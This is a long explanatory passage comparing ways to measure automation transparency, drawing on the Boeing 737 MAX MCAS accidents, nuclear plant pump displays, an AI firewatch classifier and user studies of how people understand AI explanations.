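Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the MAX. Skraaning and colleagues report that Boeing had considered a light to indicate an MCAS failure, but later came to regard MCAS as part of the speed trim system and merged the light with that system's failure indicator. Company minutes recorded a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean more certification and training.

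On October 29, 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than its counterpart. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. All 189 people on board died. A similar sensor fault preceded the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019, which killed 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives the total as 346, plus a diver who died during the recovery work. (Skraaning and colleagues print 364, probably by transposing two digits.)

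*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* calls the case a catastrophic failure of automation transparency. However, on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew recovered from the same sensor fault, even though their manual didn't mention MCAS, the system pushing the nose down. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, switched off the electric trim and continued to their destination.

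The Ethiopian crew also discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS made its final input. Knowing which switch to use was not enough to save the aircraft. Skraaning and colleagues themselves wonder whether a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required consistent readings from several sensors, the sensors had been better maintained, and the cockpit hadn't overloaded the pilots.

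### What each measure would have shown

An attribute list would have exposed the problem most easily. MCAS had no display of its own and no entry in the manual, so it would have scored close to zero for operators on any of the lists. But an assessor can score only the functions she knows about. If she had accepted Boeing's description and scored the speed trim system as a whole, its indicator and documentation could have earned points that hid the omission. She would have needed a complete inventory of automatic functions that can move a flight control, with required items for what triggers each function, how it responds to a faulty input and how to stop it.

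A transparency score also depends on the stakeholder. The flight recorder stored both sensor readings and trim movements, so on a scale like the one in IEEE 7001, the aircraft might have scored reasonably well for accident investigators even though it gave pilots almost no information.

A replication test on ordinary flights would have produced nearly perfect scores, because a pilot who had never heard of MCAS would correctly predict that the stabiliser wouldn't move by itself. To reveal this gap in knowledge, the tester would have needed to simulate a faulty sensor and ask, "You have just trimmed the nose back up. What will the stabiliser do in the next ten seconds?" A pilot who didn't know about MCAS would probably have answered, wrongly, that it wouldn't move.

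Entropy averaged over all flights would have been almost useless. Suppose, for illustration, that MCAS activated falsely on one flight in a million. The uncertainty about false activation would then be about 0.00002 bits per flight, so removing all of it would look like a negligible improvement. The assessor would have had to calculate the uncertainty for flights with a faulty sensor. They would also have had to score pilots' own predictions with log loss, because pilots who didn't know about MCAS may have been confident rather than uncertain.

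None of the three measures would have helped an assessor who shared the designers' assumptions. According to Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing wrongly assumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never require human intervention. An assessor who believed this would have had no reason to include a false activation in the checklist, the replication test or the possible outcomes used to calculate entropy. Assessors therefore need a separate analysis of what can fail, including the sensors, to identify the hazardous states.

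### Information that arrives too late to use

Boeing tested how pilots responded to unwanted MCAS movements, but its simulator tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. The NTSB found that the tests therefore left out the fault's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots' responses differed between flights, and none matched Boeing's assumptions.

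Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing had also concluded pilots could react in four seconds or less. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the condition "catastrophic". Boeing employees did not tell the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, about this result. According to CBS News, six internal reports recorded it over several years.

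Most of the transparency tests described so far gave people as much time as they wanted. A timed replication test would count an answer only if it was correct and came before a deadline set by the hazard. Suppose every reader of Display B eventually gets State 4 right, but half take more than ten seconds to check three signals and apply the rule. If the operator has ten seconds to act, the score is 50% instead of 100%. A deadline also avoids the odd trade-offs between speed and accuracy in Liu's formula.

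A method from cognitive psychology can show whether extra information slows people down. *Comparing capacity coefficient and dual task assessment of visual multitasking workload* defines workload capacity as the amount of information a person's visual system can process in a given time. The capacity coefficient compares how quickly people respond to two cues together with how quickly they respond to each alone. Let S(t) be the share of trials in which the person hasn't yet responded by time t. For a task in which either cue is enough, the standard formula is

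C(t) = ln S₁₂(t) / [ln S₁(t) + ln S₂(t)],

where the subscripts stand for cue 1, cue 2 and both together. A value of 1 means that the person handles the two cues side by side without interference. Below 1, they compete for her attention. Above 1, they help each other.

For example, suppose a temperature reading and a printed warning each indicate that a trip is coming. With either cue alone, half of the operator's responses take longer than two seconds. If she processed both cues without interference, only a quarter would take that long. If 40% do, the coefficient is ln 0.4 / (2 ln 0.5), or about 0.66. Her average response time is better with two cues than with one, but processing each cue leaves less capacity for the other. A third cue might make her slower. The rule for State 4 would need a different version of the formula, because she has to process both pressure and flow before she can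 answer.

*Workload Capacity* applies this kind of analysis to people working with an automated decision aid. It explains that average response times combine the effects of the operator and the aid, so they can hide a change in how the operator uses the aid.

*A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency* (Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, 2019) uses the coefficient to study how workload changes when a display also explains the automation's analytical principles. It demonstrates the method with data from one participant. The study shows how a designer could look for overload, but not how often transparency causes it. A useful follow-up would repeat the measurement with trained operators while unrelated alarms are sounding.

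### What regulators need from the evidence

US aviation rules already include something close to a transparency requirement. According to the NTSB's summary of the rule on crew alerts, alerts must give the crew what they need to identify an abnormal condition and decide what to do. The crew must also be able to detect and understand alerts easily in all foreseeable conditions, including when several occur at once.

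The rule didn't prevent the MAX accidents. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed. The value of a requirement to be intelligible "under all foreseeable operating conditions" depends on which conditions someone tests. The NTSB made seven recommendations in response to the accidents, and Aerospace America reports that they included testing how pilots recognise and respond to a failure together with all the alerts it could set off.

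According to Skraaning and colleagues, the safe operation of highly automated nuclear plants depends on whether operators can understand and predict the automation (comprehensibility) and whether licence holders and regulators can find out how and why it failed (traceability). Display B provides comprehensibility but not traceability.

Nuclear safety reviews also draw on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of equipment failures and human errors would lead to outcomes such as reactor core damage. A score of "6 of 7 attributes" or "75% less uncertainty" has no obvious place in that calculation until someone converts it into a probability of error or a delay in responding. For instance, if State 4 arose once a year and operators mishandled it half the time with Display A but 1% of the time with Display B, a plant could expect one mishandled trip every two years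 with A and one every century with B. A regulator could compare those rates with other risks.

Nobody has yet established the conversion for AI systems. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods for estimating human error, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's IDHEAS, leave out AI transparency and operators' trust in AI. The researchers, at the University of Illinois, intend to measure error rates in a reactor simulator under different levels of transparency and trust, then use them to estimate weighting factors for IDHEAS. The July 2026 paper describes the experiments as under way in one place and planned in another, and gives no results.

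### Probabilistic validation and the automated firewatch

In an earlier project, which produced the nuclear review by Khalid and colleagues, the Illinois group tried to provide evidence of trustworthiness when real observations are scarce. They used probabilistic validation, which estimates the uncertainty in an automated system's output and assesses whether it is acceptable for a particular use.

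Khalid and colleagues set out 12 steps, which come down to the following:

1. Analysts and experts list everything that could affect the result, and describe each uncertain quantity with a probability distribution.
2. They separate what varies by nature, such as how long a fire crew takes to assemble, from what they merely don't know, such as where in the room a fire will start.
3. A computer picks values for the unknown quantities, then runs a simulation many times with different values for the varying ones. This produces one curve of possible results. It repeats the process with other values for the unknowns, which gives a band of curves.
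4. The width of the band represents the analysts' lack of knowledge. The narrower it is, the more trustworthy they consider the system.
5. They add the uncertainty that comes from the simulation itself, compare the total with a limit set in advance, and rank the sources of uncertainty to see which to reduce first.

Their case study is the automated firewatch. They simulated a fire in a rubbish bin below electrical cables and turned it into virtual-reality images. They trained an image classifier on 10,000 of these images, taken from 200 scenarios, and it was about 98.5% accurate on validation images.

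That figure has the same weakness as the pump averages, because it doesn't separate missed fires from false alarms. If the classifier made mistakes on 1.5% of images with fires and 1.5% of images without, and one image in 10,000 from a real plant showed a fire, it would produce about 150 false alarms for every image of a fire. The figure also comes from synthetic images. Khalid and colleagues prefer data from real fires where suitable data exist. They planned to estimate the classifier's remaining uncertainty by comparing it with a second, more realistic AI classifier, but two classifiers can agree because they make the same mistake.

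The expert judgements were also incomplete. Two of six experts had replied when the group published its 2023 paper, and they disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the importance of training data quality at 3 and 5, the operating environment at 2 and 5, and the model's interpretability at 3 and 1. The interpretability question was about its effect on the classifier's performance, not about how well operators understood the system. The case study was unfinished, so it doesn't yet show that the method works.

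Even so, the model shows where transparency could enter a risk calculation. After the AI raises an alarm, an operator has to diagnose the signal and send someone to the room. In the model, this diagnosis typically takes 15 seconds, a figure from earlier work on fire response. With typical values for the other steps, about seven minutes pass before the first responder starts fighting the fire, so a clearer display that saved five seconds would make little difference. A display that kept the operator from dismissing a real alarm as another false one could matter much more, and a transparency test for the firewatch should focus on that decision.

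### Full, attainable and minimal comprehension

Requiring operators to understand every automated function completely would rule out some useful systems. Skraaning and colleagues propose three possible depths of comprehension for future nuclear plants:

- With full comprehension, operators have a deep understanding of how the automation works.
- With attainable comprehension, they can form a simplified rationale for the decisions of a system that is otherwise opaque.
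- With minimal comprehension, the automation is invisible to them, as in seeing-through design.

Each depth requires different evidence. For full comprehension, a tester can require operators to predict the system's behavior correctly in every hazardous state, including those with faulty sensors. Display B could meet this standard for the pump if operators can use it in time.

Minimal comprehension requires evidence about the machine rather than the operator. The designer has to show that the function will handle its own failures, or that no failure will require an operator to step in. Engineers can run software through far more than 3,000 trials, so low error rates are easier to demonstrate for software than for people, but only for the failures engineers think to simulate. MCAS used the minimal design without the evidence to justify it. Skraaning and colleagues leave open whether designers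 can use any general features of a problem to decide when to hide automation and when to reveal it.

Attainable comprehension is probably the most realistic goal for complex AI systems, and it is the hardest to test. Skraaning and colleagues describe the simplified rationale as a way for operators to justify the automation's decisions and build trust in them. A rationale can serve both purposes and still be wrong when it matters, as the temperature rule is in State 4. A tester should therefore look for the conditions in which the rationale fails and check that operators know them.

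## When the three measures disagree, and how to combine them

For the pump function, Display B scores better than Display A on almost every version of the three measures. The table gives the scores when all eight states are equally likely. The replication scores assume that one newcomer concludes from Display A that only high temperature trips the pump, and that another applies Display B's rule correctly.

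| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist: seven attributes, strict rater | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Checklist: seven attributes, lenient rater | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Checklist: inner workings, anchored levels | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Replication: all eight states | 87.5% | 100% |
| Replication: effect of changing one input | 75% | 100% |
| Replication: State 4 only | 0% | 100% |
| Entropy: uncertainty about a trip removed | 57% | 100% |
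| Entropy: uncertainty about the cause removed | 55% | 100% |

The percentages use different scales. Someone who always answers "trips" gets 62.5% of the states right without any display, whereas the entropy score starts at 0%. The reader of Display A gets 87.5% right, a gain of 25 of the 37.5 points available above that baseline. That is 67%, which is much closer to the entropy score of 57%. An assessor should therefore compare how the measures rank displays and ignore small differences between the raw numbers.

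### What a disagreement points to

The three measures no longer give the same ranking once the design or the reader changes. The next table uses the anchored levels for inner workings as the checklist score. The replication scores follow from the behaviour described in the first column.

| Design and reader | Checklist | Uncertainty about a trip removed | States predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display B with its rule in program code; a newcomer can't read it and always answers "trips" | 3 of 3 | 100% | 62.5% |
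| All three signals but no rule; a newcomer expects a trip whenever a reading is abnormal | 2 of 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Display A; an operator learned the rule in training and gets all three readings on a card | 1 of 3 | 57% | 100% |
| A warning light that comes on just before a trip; any reader | 0 of 3 | 100% | 100% |

With the rule in program code, the newcomer's difficulty is understanding it, so the designer should rewrite the rule instead of adding information.

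*Transparency Assessment on Level 2 Automated Vehicle HMIs* has a real example in its survey of car displays, where participants marked the icons they had used to answer each question. On the VW display, some took the "lane assist" icon as a sign that the car was steering, although lane assist intervenes only when the car is about to cross a lane marking. The survey also asked whether the driver could activate the full assistance, and neither the BMW nor the VW display had an icon that answered this. Both problems can lower a driver's score, but a checklist would have distinguished the first, which calls for a clearer icon, from the second, which calls for a new one.

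The display with all three signals but no rule gets the maximum score only because the calculation assumes an ideal reader. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) suggests how much a capable reader and a real one can differ. It trained an algorithm to do the forward prediction task that Hase and Bansal had given people, with and without two of the same types of explanation. The table shows the algorithm's accuracy after 16 training examples, the number the human participants had studied.

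| Explanation | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 70.7% |

The algorithm was 12 to 13 points more accurate than people in every condition, but the conditions ranked in the same order for both, with similar gaps between them. This suggests that a computed score might show which of two displays is better but overstate how well people will do with either. However, there were only three conditions, and the human averages are uncertain by seven to nine points in each direction.

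The trained operator predicts well because of his training, so his score would fall sharply if an engineer changed the rule without telling him. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a study where people predict bicycle rentals with a model's help. Accurate predictions might come from common sense about when people cycle, so the researchers also asked about the model's logic. In another question, participants chose from six options the range of values where they thought the model made a substantial error.

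Counterfactual questions would expose the warning light's weakness, because an operator who has only the light can't work out whether the pump would keep running if the pressure fell.

An operator may also fill a gap in the display with a guess and not realise she is guessing. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) investigates whether people notice when an explanation of an AI model lacks the information they are looking for, or invent assumptions that let them infer it anyway. The reader of Display A invents such an assumption when he decides that temperature is the only cause of a trip. A tester can check for this with one extra question, "Does this display show you everything that can trip the pump?" The right answer for Display A is no.

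Averaging the three scores into one index hides these patterns. Display A averages 72% with the strict rater's checklist score. Display B with its rule in code averages 83%, because its checklist score (6 of 7) and entropy score (100%) offset a replication score of 62.5%. An assessor who relied on the index would choose Display B, even though the newcomer predicts worse with it.

### Felt understanding and tested understanding

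No published study appears to have applied all three measures to the same system. Several studies have compared people's ratings of their own understanding with their scores on a test of it, and the two agree only weakly.

In the most informative study, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people online. Each participant saw a series of wavy lines, with a heat map over the part of each line that an AI had supposedly used to sort it into Class A or Class B. A peak in the right place meant A and a valley meant B, but participants had to work this out from feedback on 20 practice lines. They then predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines. The researchers had simulated the AI, so they knew its rule and could shift the heat map to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part that determined the class, depending on the group.

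Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct heat maps and 52.5% with the worst ones (chance was 50%). Yet 37% of the group with the worst heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with correct ones.

Participants rated the explanations on five statements. Their ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with accuracy (at most 0.24, averaged over the groups). A high Cronbach's alpha is therefore not enough on its own, because a questionnaire can be consistent and still be a poor guide to what people can predict. The correlations with accuracy were higher (0.28 to 0.43) in the group with fully correct heat maps, but that group had only 51 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the highest correlation runs from about 0.18 to 0.63.

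The same experiment shows how often people can give right answers for the wrong reasons. In the group with correct heat maps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 named the right one, nine named a wrong one and two reported none. Some may have known the pattern without being able to put it into words.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels. They validated it with 200 people, then used it in another study of 200 in which a program classified the sentiment of texts. They varied whether the program explained its answers and how random its behaviour was. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how well people predicted it. Randomness made people's predictions worse but did not make the program feel less predictable.

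Entropy would be a useful third measure here. Randomness in a system limits how well even an ideal reader can predict it, and researchers could calculate this limit before anyone took part. The ratings had some value, since people who found the program more predictable tended to predict it better. Trust, however, was negatively associated with correct predictions.

In the car display survey, which Liu reprints in his dissertation, drivers' ratings were also only weakly correlated with their test scores (0.25). Each of the 33 participants took the test on ten displays and rated from 1 to 5 how easy each one was to understand. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, novices gave the BMW display an average of 0.71 but scored 0.32 on the test, and experienced users gave it 0.67 but scored 0.45. Ratings were higher than test scores for every display at both levels of experience. The test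 score also falls when a participant takes longer to answer, so this gap does not by itself prove overconfidence. The weak correlation is better evidence that the two measures capture different things.

Hase and Bansal likewise found that people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them answer counterfactual questions. The same may be true of doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 33 studies of whether clinicians understood an AI's explanations, 25 of which reported a benefit. The studies typically used ratings of clarity, structured tasks or usability questionnaires, so the count of 25 combines clinicians' own sense of understanding with understanding that was tested. One of the 33 studies compared perceived and tested understanding across six types of output and found that they often differed.

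Research on situation awareness has a longer record of the same problem. Salmon's *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* compares three methods on one planning task: questions during a pause, self-ratings afterwards, and an interview. Their results did not correlate significantly with each other, and only the questions during a pause correlated with performance. Van de Merwe and colleagues found nine transparency experiments that measured situation awareness, some with such questions and others with self-ratings, so a count of how many found an improvement combines results from different kinds of measure.

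Ratings are still worth collecting next to a test, because a tester can use them to find operators who are wrong and feel certain.

### Cost and judgement

The three methods need different materials and different people, and this decides when a designer can use them.

| | Checklist | Entropy | Replication test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | drawings or a manual, and written criteria | the system's rule or records of its behaviour, what the display shows in each state, and a probability for each state | a mock-up or prototype, participants, and the system's true output for each case |
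| Earliest stage | first drawings | once engineers have settled the rule and the signals | a paper mock-up for untimed questions; a simulator for timed ones |
| Who does the work | two or more trained raters | an analyst, with engineers who know the system | a tester, with operators as participants |
| Hardest part | criteria that raters read the same way | probabilities for rare or related faults | enough operators, and cases that matter |
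| Where judgement enters | items, wording, scores and weights | the unknown, its probabilities, and what the reader already knows | cases, participants, time limit, and what counts as correct |

Replication tests are cheap when any educated adult can take part. Baer and colleagues paid their participants £3 each, or £600 overall, for sessions that typically lasted about 12 minutes. Licensed reactor operators are much harder to find, and each hour in a full-scope simulator also occupies instructors and equipment. A designer comparing several dozen layouts can't test them all this way.

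A checklist takes the least effort to repeat and a replication test takes the most, with entropy in between. Calculating entropy takes minutes for the pump, but building a credible probability model for a function with 30 inputs could take more effort than a small test with operators. Plants that already have a probabilistic risk assessment can take some of the probabilities from it.

Judgement affects all three methods. In the replication test, for instance, Display A can score anything from 0% to 87.5%, depending on which states the tester includes.

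Testers also have to interpret some answers. In Baer and colleagues' study, two coders initially disagreed about 27 of the participants' 200 descriptions of the AI's pattern, even though both coders knew the true rule. Two readers may also draw different conclusions from the same explanation, so *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which tests whether explanations help people predict a language model, asks them only what the explanation logically implies. This makes the answers more consistent but leaves out the looser guesses that people make in practice.

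Measuring entropy still requires judgement. Display A's score can be 33% or 75%, depending on which unknown the assessor chooses and which probabilities they use, and they could defend either score. By comparison, the strict and lenient raters' checklist scores for the same display were only 14 percentage points apart.

One advantage of the calculation is that its assumptions are easier to examine than a rater's reasons for ticking a box. The analyst has to write her assumptions down as numbers, so a colleague who disagrees with one can change it and see at once whether Display B still wins.

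### A combined procedure

The methods have complementary strengths, so it makes sense to apply them in order of effort, starting with the easiest, and to use the results of each to choose what to examine with the next. The procedure below is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested all of it.

1. Engineers and operators list the automatic functions and the states, including sensor faults, in which a wrong expectation could cause harm.
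2. Two raters score each design against anchored levels. They send back any design that lacks a required item, such as the rule that stops the pump.
3. An analyst calculates how much uncertainty each remaining display leaves, and ranks the states by how surprising the system's behaviour would be to an ideal reader.
4. A tester asks operators to predict the system's behaviour in the most surprising states, in the hazardous ones, and in a few ordinary ones for comparison. Operators give a probability and a reason, within the time they would have in the plant. A control group answers without the display.
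5. The designer uses the pattern of scores to decide what to change. The tester then repeats the test with new cases and, if possible, new operators.

With Display A, the raters would stop at the second step if they required the full rule. Suppose they don't require it. With all states equally likely, the only uncertainty left is in States 1 to 4, where an ideal reader gives a trip a 25% chance. The surprise is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits in State 4, where the pump trips, and −log₂ 0.75 = 0.415 bits in the other three, so State 4 goes to the top of the list.

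States should be ranked by surprise rather than by their contribution to the average, because an average gives little weight to rare states. With plant weighting, Display A leaves a negligible average uncertainty of 0.016 bits, but the surprise in State 4 rises to 9.4 bits because a trip at normal temperature is now a 1-in-696 event.

For a large system, the analyst can use a simpler search that requires no probabilities. She looks for pairs of states that appear identical on the display but in which the system behaves differently, like States 1 and 4 on Display A. A computer can search simulation records for such pairs, but it will miss any state the simulation never produces, which is why the list of hazards comes first.

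The calculation can't find every problem. Nothing about Display B would surprise an ideal reader, so the ranking is empty, yet an operator who misreads "or" as "and" will be wrong in States 4 to 7. The fourth step includes hazardous and ordinary states to catch such mistakes. If operators fail in those states, the designer should work on the display's wording, its layout or the training, because the display already has the information.

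The screening can also reject something useful. The warning light gets 0 out of 3 for inner workings, but an operator with five seconds to act might do better with it than with three signals and a rule. Raters should therefore apply required items to the whole display, which could contain both the rule and the light.

The closest thing to a test of this approach is *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024). It used simulated users to find which kind of explanation suits which task, then confirmed the relationships with people. For counterfactual questions, people did best with explanations that stayed stable across cases. For forward prediction, short explanations worked as well as fully faithful ones without time pressure and better with it. The simulation had to include a limit on mental effort to predict this, and an entropy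 calculation for an ideal reader has no such limit.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers left out one forward prediction condition because its simulated effect was small, so the human study shows more about large differences between explanations than about the small ones between two reasonable displays. The participants also used explanations of a model rather than displays in a control room.

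The tester still needs a pass mark. Liu suggests deriving one from driving safety. Researchers would measure how test scores relate to dangerous steering, find the lowest score that avoids it, and keep displays below that score off public roads. In his simulator, drivers with the most confusing display corrected the car's drift late and abruptly, while those with the clearest one reacted earlier. He offers this as an illustration and has not yet established a threshold.

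A fair trial of the combined procedure would use a function small enough to test completely, such as the pump. Operators would predict its behaviour in all eight states with several displays, and the researchers would count how many mistakes fell in states that the screening had picked out. If many fell elsewhere, the screening would save money but miss errors that the test was supposed to find.
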